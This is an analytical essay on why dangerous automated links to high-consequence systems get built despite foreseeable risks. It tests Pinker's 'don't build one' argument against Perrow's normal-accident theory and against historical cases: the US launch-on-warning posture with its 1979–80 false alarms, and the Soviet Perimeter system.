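# Why dangerous automated links to high-consequence systems get built anyway

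## The belief that no one would build a reckless link, and how to test it

An automated link is a connection through which a machine's output acts on another system, with at most a brief human decision in between. Examples include a thermostat that fires a boiler, a program that sends orders to a stock exchange, and a relay that cuts off an overloaded power line. Most automated links can do little harm. A few act on high-consequence systems, such as nuclear forces, financial markets, power grids and airliners, whose failure can kill many people or do very large damage that is hard to reverse.

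People have argued about these connections for nearly as long as computers have existed. In the 1950s, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that a machine able to learn and decide would not necessarily decide as people would have. The dispute matters more now because many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe include a step where people give a machine control over something dangerous. Sceptics often reject this step, arguing that no competent designer would connect a machine that nobody could trust to something that could kill thousands.

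### Pinker's version

The psychologist Steven Pinker puts the sceptical case well in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter of the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He grants that one can always imagine a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamper-proof, and his advice is "Don't build one."

The quip rests on the argument that a machine, however clever, can do nothing to the physical world until people connect it to factories, power supplies and other equipment. Pinker thinks it is self-refuting to imagine that those people would be gifted enough to build a superintelligent system and foolish enough to give it control without testing how it worked. Engineers normally develop a technology in increments, design it to meet several conditions at once, test it before using it and keep adjusting it for safety.

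Pinker also offers an explanation of why they behave this way. Around 1900, Western societies put up with shocking rates of death and mutilation in factories, homes and vehicles. As people came to place a higher value on life, governments and engineers used accident statistics to write regulations and redesign machines. As an example of restraint, he adds that rich countries have long had the means to put a networked camera in every bar and bedroom, but their governments have lacked both the will and the power to do it. On a generous reading, the assumption can hold even if many engineers are careless, so long as institutions notice harm and make people stop causing it. The defence writer P. W. Singer argues similarly in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch.

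Pinker was writing about machines with total control of the physical world, which nobody has built. A badly designed link to a single missile force or stock exchange would count against his premise that people who build powerful technology do not heedlessly connect it to dangerous things, though it would not contradict him directly.

### How good is the safety record?

Pinker writes that rates of industrial, domestic and transport deaths have fallen by "more than 95 (and often 99) percent" since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century. Official figures support this for roads. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), in *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), gives 24.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 and 1.19 in 2024, a fall of 95 percent. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates 1.10 for 2025. Air travel has also become far safer, even measured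 from a much later starting point. *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, from MIT News, reports estimates by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra that the risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22.

The round number does not hold for every kind of accident. In *The Future of Progress*, a chapter of *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2018) reports that Americans' risk of being killed fell over the 20th century by 99 percent in planes, 96 percent in cars and 95 percent at work, but by 92 percent for fires, 90 percent for drowning, 88 percent for pedestrians and only 59 percent for falls. Different starting dates may explain some of the gap, but the downward trend is large and real.

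Whether the trend carries over to high-consequence systems depends on how it came about. Pinker credits feedback from accident statistics, which can be collected only after accidents happen. The death rate per mile on American roads took seventeen years to halve after 1921, and the FHWA's yearly counts add up to about 480,000 road deaths from 1921 through 1938. Engineers and legislators could learn from so many crashes because each was small and separate from the others. A nuclear war started by a false alarm would provide only one data point, and there might be no one left to study it.

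Aviation partly answers this worry, since it kept getting safer after crashes had become rare. Barnett attributes the gains to collision avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of regulators and accident investigators. Near misses can also provide the warnings that disasters would, if people report them. The reporting system that NASA has run for American aviation since the 1970s has drawn thousands of reports a year by promising immunity in all but extreme cases. But this safety depends on particular institutions, and a country does not get it automatically by flying the same aircraft. In 2018–22, the passenger death rate per boarding in the countries with the weakest records was 36.5 times that in the best group. Pinker's evidence therefore supports the claim that people make technology safe where they get frequent warnings and have organisations that act on them. Whether those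 conditions hold has to be checked for each link.

### Three claims inside the assumption

"No one would build it" sounds like a single claim, but it contains at least three, and all of them have to be true:

1. Designers see the danger.
2. Designers who see the danger are free to refuse.
3. Refusal by some designers is enough to prevent the link.

"Designers" has to include not just engineers but also the officers, executives and officials who specify a system, pay for it and switch it on.

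Most of Pinker's evidence is about tests and accident statistics, which help people see the danger. He gives less evidence that people are free to refuse to build something they know is dangerous. His camera example is about a public that would not tolerate surveillance, and it doesn't show what happens to an engineer whose employer, customer or commander wants a dangerous link built.

The claim that some refusals are enough to prevent a link is probably the most demanding. If twenty organisations could each build the link, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all twenty would refuse is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. Real organisations' decisions are not independent. A treaty or regulation can bind all of them at once, which raises the figure, while fear that a rival will go ahead lowers it. A few refusals can also be enough if they come from people who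 control a licence or part that everyone needs. Still, good sense among most designers does not by itself prevent a link from being built.

### What makes a link reckless

A reckless link is an automated link that someone built even though its dangerous failure was foreseeable and a safer alternative was available. The designer need not have actually foreseen the failure. If a designer never asked what a false alarm would do, the link is still reckless if a routine analysis would have answered the question and a safer design was available. A link that fails in a way nobody could have worked out in advance is not reckless, however bad the result.

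An automatic link is not necessarily reckless. Automatic systems can save lives, as Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) suggests for road vehicles, and human operators can make matters worse. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania involved both automatic and human control. According to Ohio University's *Book Review* of a study of such accidents, an automatic shutdown successfully drove control rods into the core as it heated up. A relief valve then stuck open and drained coolant, while a light on the control panel indicated that it had closed. Misled by the light, the operators followed standard procedure and cut back the emergency cooling water that the core needed.

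### Complexity and coupling

Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist, turned to accidents when someone asked him for a paper on Three Mile Island. His book *Normal Accidents* (1999) sorts risky systems along two dimensions. Interactive complexity is the tendency of separate failures to affect one another in ways nobody planned or expected. Tight coupling means that the parts are so closely connected that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies or staff. Designers must put in every buffer beforehand, whereas people can improvise in a loosely coupled system.

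Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells Perrow's example of someone trying to get to a job interview. The coffee pot cracks. The car keys are locked inside, and the spare is on loan. A neighbour's car has a dead generator, and a bus strike rules out the only other way into town. Each failure is trivial, and each had a backup. The complexity lies in connections nobody designed, such as the one between a coffee pot and a spare key. The coupling lies mostly in the interview's fixed time. If the employer had been willing to see candidates at any time that week, the applicant would have lost only a morning to the same failures.

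Perrow thinks that serious accidents are bound to happen sooner or later in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however hard people try to prevent them. He calls these "normal accidents" because they follow from the system's structure, though he allows that they may be rare. Extra safeguards do not always help. Princeton University Press's summary of his book *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system contributed to the meltdown. That is awkward for Pinker, who attributes progress largely to added devices and rules.

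AHRQ's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a short notice from the US government's health-care research agency, calls the theory more pessimistic than its rival, high-reliability theory. Proponents of high-reliability theory study organisations that run hazardous operations for long periods without catastrophe. Perrow himself accepts that better organisation and "technological fixes" made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled.

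Complexity limits what designers can predict, since no list of possible interactions is ever complete, but coupling is usually easier to see. A designer may not know which fault will come first and still know, from the drawings, that an operator will have two minutes to deal with it. So "we could not have predicted that fault" is a weaker excuse than it sounds when the builders knew that no fault would leave time for correction.

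Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserves "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tried very hard to be safe, a distinction that helps clarify the word "reckless". He excludes the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster because the plant's owner, TEPCO, later admitted that it had chosen to ignore warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He treats the 2008 financial crisis in much the same way. Tight coupling let the failures spread, but risk assessors, government agencies and investors had given warnings for years, and firms were making too much money to listen. Neither case depended on an automated link, but both show that the owners of a complex, tightly coupled system may have known the risks, so the system's structure alone can't determine whether they are to blame.

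### What would count for and against

In any particular case, the verdict depends on what people knew beforehand, who objected, what alternative they had and who made the decision.

A written warning, a failed test or an earlier near miss counts against the assumption if the builders went ahead without fixing the fault. It counts in the assumption's favour if the warning stopped them, or if a careful search finds that nobody had reason to expect the failure. It also matters who knew about the danger. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop in Virginia after its crew misread the situation, partly because of a confusing map. Perrow recounts that United Airlines had already warned its own pilots about that hazard through an internal reporting scheme. People in the industry had therefore foreseen the danger, but the warning had not reached the TWA crew.

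Objections help show whether people who see a danger are free to prevent it. If an engineer objects and the organisation drops the link, Pinker's account is right in that case. If a manager overrules the engineer, someone saw the danger and could not prevent it. Silence is harder to interpret, because people keep quiet both when they see no problem and when they expect to be punished for speaking up.

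The alternative must have been available at the time and practical for the builders. Perrow favours modular designs, in which a failure in one part stays there, and notes that they compete with designs promoted for their efficiency and speed. If the only other option was comparably dangerous, building the link may have been a grim choice without being a reckless one. It also matters who decided to build the link. A link that its own engineers wanted and understood is the most direct counterexample to Pinker. A link that a government or a board imposed on them is evidence against the idea that engineers are free to refuse, and one that a firm built because its competitors already had it is evidence against the idea that it is enough for some people to refuse.

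### Hindsight and missing refusals

Anyone who asks these questions about a disaster already knows how it ended, and that knowledge distorts the answers. In a 1975 study, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events and told some of them an outcome. Those who were told an outcome judged it more likely, whether or not it had really happened. They were largely unaware of the effect and overestimated what they would have known without being told.

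The evidence for that experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a record of replication attempts, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. But related effects appear among people who investigate accidents. *Investigators are human too*, a study of patient-safety inquiries, found that participants assigned staff more responsibility when the harm to the patient was worse. They rated incidents as fairly avoidable, at about 4 out of 5, regardless of severity, which the study suggests may itself be an effect of hindsight.

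The best protection against hindsight bias is to judge designers on documents written before the failure and to check how many similar warnings were about things that never went wrong. A memo predicting disaster is much weaker evidence if it was one of several hundred in the file than if it was the only one.

The evidence is also subject to selection bias. Disasters get inquiries, hearings and books, while an engineer who talks a committee out of a dangerous connection leaves, at most, a line in the minutes. Pinker illustrates the general problem in a passage of *Enlightenment Now*, reprinted by the blog Cafe Hayek (2019), by pointing out that the inventor of the highway guard rail did not win a Nobel Prize. A collection of notorious failures will therefore make designers look more reckless than they are, and so will hindsight.

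Concealment has the opposite effect. When Perrow tried to study American chemical plants, companies and trade associations generally told him they did not want to wash their dirty linen in public. Many of the accidents he describes come from European firms because they talked more openly. Dangerous links that have not yet failed, or that failed without killing anyone, may be missing from the record for similar reasons, and military secrecy makes such omissions more likely.

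One well-documented reckless link would refute the claim that no one would build one. But such cases can't show how often designers build them, because nobody has counted the times designers refused. A defender of Pinker can therefore weaken the claim from "no one would" to "hardly anyone would". That is still reassuring for cars, because a bad design usually kills a few people at a time and engineers can then change it. It is much less reassuring for a nuclear arsenal, where a single exception could cause a catastrophe.

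## Launch on warning: when the time to decide shrinks

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors indicate an attack and before the first warhead lands. The United States has planned for it since the 1970s. This case is hard to reconcile with Pinker's argument, because the people involved knew that their warning systems gave false alarms, and several of them wrote that launch on warning might start a war by accident. The government still built the capability, in small steps over about twenty years.

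The military reason for launching on warning was that US intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sat in fixed silos. If Soviet missiles became accurate enough to destroy the silos, a president who waited for the first explosions might have few ICBMs left to fire. Launching during the half hour that the Soviet missiles were in flight would let the president use them all. Officials also spoke of "launch under attack". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, gave it the same definition as "launch on warning", though some commanders used it to mean launching only after confirming that an attack was real.

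### From sensor to launch crew

Senators Hart and Goldwater described the warning chain at the end of the 1970s in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch. Radars then tracked the missile itself, which gave a check based on a different physical effect. Coastal radars would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), an older set of radars, would detect ICBMs several minutes after the satellites did.

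Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, processed the signals and sent the results to three other command posts. These were the Pentagon's post, its backup in Maryland, and the post of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the main coastal radar system also fed all four posts directly. Everything up to this point was automatic, so nobody had to approve a warning before it appeared on the screens.

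People took over from there. Duty officers who saw something odd opened a missile display conference, a call between the command posts. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The last stage was a missile attack conference, which included the president. As of October 1980, nobody had convened one for a real warning. The president, or in some circumstances a commander with delegated authority, would then have to give the launch order.

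Estimates of the remaining steps vary. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified records, reproduces a 1970s study by analysts at the contractor McDonnell Douglas. The analysts allowed four minutes to decode and transmit the order and eleven for the crews to authenticate and execute it. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBM, disagreed and thought the crews needed three minutes at most. In 1975 analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, estimated that the missiles could reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

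These figures allow a rough estimate of the time left to decide. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning. Subtracting RAND's seven minutes from the lower figure, and another six for officers to assess the warning (about what they needed in a 1979 false alarm), leaves some 12 minutes to reach the president, explain the situation and get a decision. With only the 15 minutes of warning that BMEWS gave, two minutes would remain. A submarine attack might leave no time. A 1981 Pentagon report examined a case with 3.5 minutes between the first missile breaking the water and attacks on the command system, and concluded that no combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough.

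Launch on warning had a human in the loop, since a person had to approve a launch before the machines carried it out. It still fits the definition of an automated link, because that person had to decide within minutes, relying almost entirely on what computers displayed.

### How the posture grew

People were discussing launch on warning before the equipment for it existed. In 1958 a State Department official listed situations in which Britain and the United States might consult before retaliating, including one in which sensors had detected an attack but nothing had landed. A year later the MIT professor Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower that early detection could give the United States time to fire its missiles before it lost them.

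BMEWS arrived in the early 1960s. In late 1961 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, assured a senator that 15 minutes was long enough to assess a warning, confer with the president, and launch all the bombers on alert and many of the Atlas missiles then in service. Minuteman missiles followed in 1962, and the Air Force secretary told President Kennedy that the first 20 could launch in 30 seconds.

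Warning helped get bombers into the air, and quick-firing missiles were useful against Soviet bases that planners wanted to hit early in a war. Together they made launch on warning possible, without committing anyone to it. In 1968 SAC staff called "fire on warning" the "best military answer" to a Soviet attempt to pin down American missiles by exploding warheads above their silos. They judged it politically unacceptable for the time being, but expected the objections to fade as warning systems improved. They also noted which safety rules and crew checklists would have to change.

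The infrared satellites went into service in the early 1970s. Blair recalled practising launch on warning "a hundred times" as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974. Presidents, at the other end of the chain of command, practised far less. According to the National Security Archive, none took part in a simulated missile attack conference until Jimmy Carter did later in the decade.

Carter's administration reviewed all of US nuclear strategy in 1977 and 1978. Pentagon analysts found that the United States apparently already had an operational capability to launch on warning, and advised against depending on it. A president could decide in a few minutes to retaliate, they wrote, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." A parallel study of targeting recommended an interim, limited option for ICBMs only. It was to be ready in 1981 or 1982, and planners were to keep it out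 of the war plan until it fitted with the plan's other options. A Minuteman-only option nevertheless entered the plan on 1 October 1979, and planners added bombers and submarine missiles to it during the 1980s.

That date is the nearest thing in the declassified record to a decision to adopt launch on warning, and by then the radars, satellites, missiles and drilled crews were all in place. The date when planners first believed they could launch on warning is still classified, and Blair thought the capability had evolved gradually. Incremental development, which Pinker counts among the habits that keep technology safe, made this system less safe, because each step had a sensible purpose of its own and none required anyone to defend the finished system.

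### The objections

By 1960, while BMEWS was still under construction, analysts for the National Security Council's planning board had described the central flaw. Unlike a bomber, a missile launched on a false warning could not turn back. They thought it "questionable" that doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles solely on information from a warning system, and they doubted that BMEWS or its successors could give early warning that deserved high confidence.

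McNamara's objection carried more weight because he could withhold funding. When General Bernard Schriever argued for early-warning satellites because they would permit launch on warning, McNamara reportedly replied angrily that the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, even if they had to build 10,000 Minutemen to ensure that enough survived. The story rests on a witness's later recollection, but McNamara did rule against deploying the satellites in August 1962. He gave other reasons: they cost too much, they duplicated existing systems, and hardened silos made early warning less important. His decision stood for several years, until officials became convinced that the satellites could work.

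The Nixon White House also attacked the idea. A briefing paper in early 1969 called it "dangerous and irresponsible" and noted that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. The White House had a motive to exaggerate, since it wanted to build missile defences and opponents of the defences in Congress were suggesting launch on warning as an alternative. Paul Nitze, a hawkish Pentagon veteran, had no such motive and worried as much as anyone about a Soviet first strike on Minuteman, yet in 1970 he said that launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a "time of intense crisis". He conceded that the United States might "be forced" into it if the missiles came to look vulnerable. The other choices he listed included giving up land-based missiles and relying on submarines.

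William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, objected when the option entered the war plan. On 3 October 1979, two days after the new plan took effect, the Pentagon's command post telephoned him at four in the morning. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, that a radar on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile towards the waters off Oregon. He wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. No second radar confirmed the track, and the source turned out to be an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom wrote that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but with only "uncertain data on which no confident decision could have been made."

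Five days later, in a White House memorandum titled *Launch From Under Attack* (1979), he called the new option "most unwise". He argued that the warning system was "just not good enough" to confirm an attack on the missiles, and that an enemy would probably attack and disable it. The option was also aimed largely at Soviet silos that would be empty by then. Odom urged Brzezinski to ask the defence secretary to withdraw it. The memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski's desk.

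People with access to the officials who could have acted had therefore foreseen the danger. Whether the posture was reckless depends on whether there was a safer alternative, and its defenders had an argument about that.

### The case for keeping the option

Harold Brown argued in 1970 that the option to launch on warning could help deter a Soviet attack without ever being used, and he acted on this as Carter's defence secretary. A Soviet general planning to destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos would have to consider that the silos might be empty when his warheads arrived. He would then have used up his own missiles and provoked full American retaliation, which Brown thought made the attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. Brown admitted that launch on warning was not a "sure tactic", and he wanted the capability without a doctrine that committed anyone to using it.

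Officials of both parties came to value uncertainty about whether the United States would launch on warning. In 1975 Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational to the Soviets". President Reagan signed a directive stating that the United States did not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but that Soviet planners must be left with "strong uncertainty" about what it would do.

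This argument is serious and may have been right about Soviet planners, but the bluff requires real equipment. To make the threat believable, the United States had to have missiles that could launch within minutes and crews who had practised launching them, and both would still be in place during a false alarm. The Soviet Union could reason the same way. During the Carter administration, American intelligence reported that as many as 70 percent of Soviet ICBMs might be ready to launch in about three minutes. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering a strike if its leaders were dead.

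Submarines were the obvious alternative, because a country with missiles hidden at sea could absorb an attack on its silos and still retaliate. The RAND analysts of 1975 favoured developing a launch-on-warning capability for its deterrent value, but even they did not think the survival of the ICBMs was important enough to justify depending on it. The submarine alternative makes it hard to argue that launch on warning was the only way to deter a first strike, though Brown could fairly reply that it was cheap, available quickly, and useful as an addition.

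Later presidents disliked the posture but kept it. As a candidate, George W. Bush said that so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch". Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack in nuclear planning. Neither took the missiles off alert, and the National Security Archive suggests they may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon. Carter's staff had met the same obstacle. His 1980 directive on nuclear targeting kept the launch-on-warning options as part of what the National Security Archive calls a bureaucratic compromise, because SAC's leaders believed their pre-planned attacks were critical to national defence. Incentives probably matter too, since a president who removes the option quarrels with the military at once, while nobody can point to an accident that the change prevented.

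### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a month after Odom's memorandum, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. According to the U.S. Space Force, engineers had scheduled a software test that simulated a world war on an off-line backup system. The simulated attack got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

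Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) forwarded, through Brzezinski, a memorandum in which Brown explained the incident to Carter. The system had sent the false warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain automatically, as its designers intended. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars, which were working normally, were reporting no launches over their direct lines. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight minutes for NORAD to be confident that there was no attack.

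By then at least ten fighters had taken off. The airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that Minuteman launch centres received a preliminary warning of a massive attack. Both accounts can be true, since the crews could have been warned without being ordered to prepare for launch.

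A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continually sending a filler message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's officers saw nothing wrong on their own screens, which got their data by another route, and they had no display of what they were sending out.

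In the early hours of 3 June, SAC's screens showed two submarine missiles, and then 200. Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), gives the timing. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screens also showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 ICBMs that had supposedly landed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew that nothing was happening. The conference prompted an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off as a precaution, even though NORAD had just confirmed that there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

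Three days later, engineers ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missile warnings reappeared, a software patch meant to catch them failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater found that the officers had disbelieved the data because the sensors reported nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and command posts had different numbers. The senators concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, and the evidence supports them. No missile left its silo, no bomber took off, and starting engines is reversible. Designers had included the direct lines from the sensors because they expected the computers to fail. So far, this fits Pinker's account of careful engineering.

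After the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD changed the format of the filler message and installed a screen showing its outgoing warnings. A Joint Staff talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), records a new rule that SAC would not ready its forces until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors' data supported it. The Air Force had already paid for a separate test centre after the November 1979 alarm. It cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

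The auditors also reported that the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use standard military computers that were inadequate for its work, in one case over its protests. They attributed the false alarms to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages, not to those computers. Even without hindsight, it was clear that a line test should not look like a nuclear attack warning with the numbers left blank, and that a simulated war should not run on equipment connected to the real display. Officials were more worried in private than in public. Brown told Carter that the situation was "very serious". In 1985 GAO witnesses told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and GAO auditors reported that year that false events were still occurring.

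### Why a crisis is the dangerous time

The officers of 1979 and 1980 also had reason to doubt the warnings because nobody expected a war at the time. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the chance that a warning is real depends on how likely war seemed beforehand.

Suppose that a serious false alarm occurs once every 150 days on average, and that a real attack would always cause an alarm. The figure of 150 days is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, or one about every 137 days, and none of them concerned an attack. Suppose also that in ordinary times the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The probability that an alarm is real is then the chance of an attack divided by the chance of any alarm:

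0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.99999 × 1/150) ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15 percent.

Now suppose that a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 100:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/150) ≈ 0.60, or 60 percent.

The equipment and the picture on the screen are the same in both cases. In ordinary times, an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would be right more than 99.8 percent of the time. That is reassuring about accidents, but it is also why Brown worried that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real one. In the crisis, dismissing every alarm would be wrong six times out of ten, while believing every alarm would be wrong the other four times, and a launch on any of those four would start a nuclear war by mistake.

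A 1 in 100 daily chance of attack is very high, since it adds up to 12 percent over thirteen days, the length of the Cuban missile crisis. The chance of at least one false alarm in that time is about 8 percent, which is low but far from negligible. False warnings did occur during the Cuban crisis, as the National Security Archive notes, and some involved NORAD. The example may also be too optimistic in assuming a constant rate of false alarms. Operators often reposition sensors in a crisis, and such changes already routinely caused odd readings.

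A second sensor makes a confirmed alarm much more likely to be real. If it always confirmed a real attack and wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in a hundred, an alarm that both sensors reported would be real about 13 percent of the time in peace and more than 99 percent of the time in the crisis. This is the best technical argument for the American system, and the McDonnell Douglas analysts relied on it when they called the chance of two matching false alarms "infinitesimal". But it requires the two sensors to fail independently and enough time to wait for the second. Odom's early-morning alarm shows how much officers could depend on waiting. The duty officer did not raise the alert further, partly because there was no radar track and partly because the predicted moment of impact was passing. Officers cannot use that second test if they have to launch their own missiles before impact.

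## Perimeter: automation to make a threat credible

American planners feared losing their missiles before a president could decide to fire them. Soviet planners mostly expected to wait for proof of an attack rather than launch before impact, but a first strike on Moscow might kill everyone who could give the order to retaliate. Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, was a system for retaliating even then. Soviet engineers even designed a version in which no human made the final decision.

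### The order that might never come

Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). Their radars stood on Soviet territory and gave too little warning, while American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet force in its silos. Enough missiles would survive a first strike to retaliate, provided a launch order could reach them.

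That condition was doubtful. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) collects the testimony of retired Soviet officers and officials. One of them, Aleksei Kalashnikov, had headed the technical committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles. He calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale attack, partly because its communications were fragile. A single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. The rocket forces' research institute estimated 10 percent. General Andrian Danilevich, who wrote strategy for the General Staff, the Soviet high command, recalled that planners thought a tenth of the arsenal would do unacceptable damage. The institute's estimate barely met that standard, and Kalashnikov's was far below it.

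David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the Soviet arms programmes, told Daily Kos in 2009 that the Soviet leaders' fear of "decapitation" dated from the late 1970s. NATO was then preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on strategic arms to the Communist Party's Central Committee, told Hines that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

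Soviet safety measures had made the problem worse. Danilevich said that engineers first worked to ensure that nobody could launch a weapon without authority, and then had to solve "the opposite question" of guaranteeing a launch. Podvig reports that they wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But a missile that only a few people can unlock can't be launched if those people are dead. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the United States let commanders lower down give the order. Doing the same would have meant giving up some of the central control that the Soviet locks protected.

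Even a leader who was still alive might not order retaliation. Danilevich described a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had to press a button to authorise it. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked his defence minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise.

### From activation to launch

In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leaders sent what Podvig calls a preliminary command. He believes sending it required a conference call that included the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The command did not itself launch anything, so he thinks the threshold for sending it was not prohibitively high.

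The preliminary command also gave a reserve command post permission to order a launch if certain conditions were met. In Blair's version, the General Staff sent part of the code that unlocked the missiles to a special radio station, which could then operate independently.

Once Perimeter was active, its sensors monitored for the light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If they detected an attack, the system tested the lines to the General Staff. The journalist Nicholas Thompson said in an interview published by KPBS that the system would shut itself off if anyone answered. If nobody did, the power to retaliate passed to a junior officer in a bunker.

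Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay that relies heavily on Hoffman's book, describes three duty officers in a deep, spherical bunker. They could fire the command rockets if all three conditions on a short checklist were met: the leaders had given permission in advance, there were signs of a nuclear attack, and contact with the leadership had been lost.

These rockets carried radio transmitters, and their silos could withstand more than twice the blast pressure that ordinary Soviet silos could. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they would pass over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order. Blair describes a test on 13 November 1984 that used most of the chain. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, activated the radio station near Moscow, which sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The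 rocket relayed the order from space to an intercontinental missile, which flew to Kamchatka in the far east.

The crews in the missile fields had no part in this last stage, since the broadcast would launch their missiles directly. That made the stage an automated link, even if the officers in the bunker were completely free to refuse, and it removed an informal safeguard. Beudot, citing Hoffman, says that officers who received launch orders in earlier exercises often telephoned headquarters to check them. The calls were a nuisance to planners who wanted quick obedience, but they would have been valuable if an order had been a mistake.

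### How automatic was it?

Witnesses broadly agree about the command rockets. They disagree about whether a person had to decide to fire them.

General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been in charge of the rocket forces' control systems, gave the most alarming account. His December 1992 interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. He said that the Dead Hand was in place and would launch all the remaining missiles even if every leader were dead, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that it was not switched on and would be activated only during a crisis.

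Kataev described two ways of firing the command rockets. The leaders could order the launch themselves if they had too little time for the normal procedure. Or they could remove a central block and let sensors connected to each rocket trigger the launch, on the assumption that everyone with authority would be dead by then. He said the missiles were "definitely operational by the early 1980s". Hines had asked only about the missiles, so this answer does not show when the automatic trigger became operational.

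Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of the Soviet missile industry's main research institute, contradicted both men in September 1993. He told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger. The institute's director, Iurii Mozzhorin, approved the concept, as did Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for military industry. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told Hines that the trigger existed. Hines infers that Akhromeev rejected it after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984.

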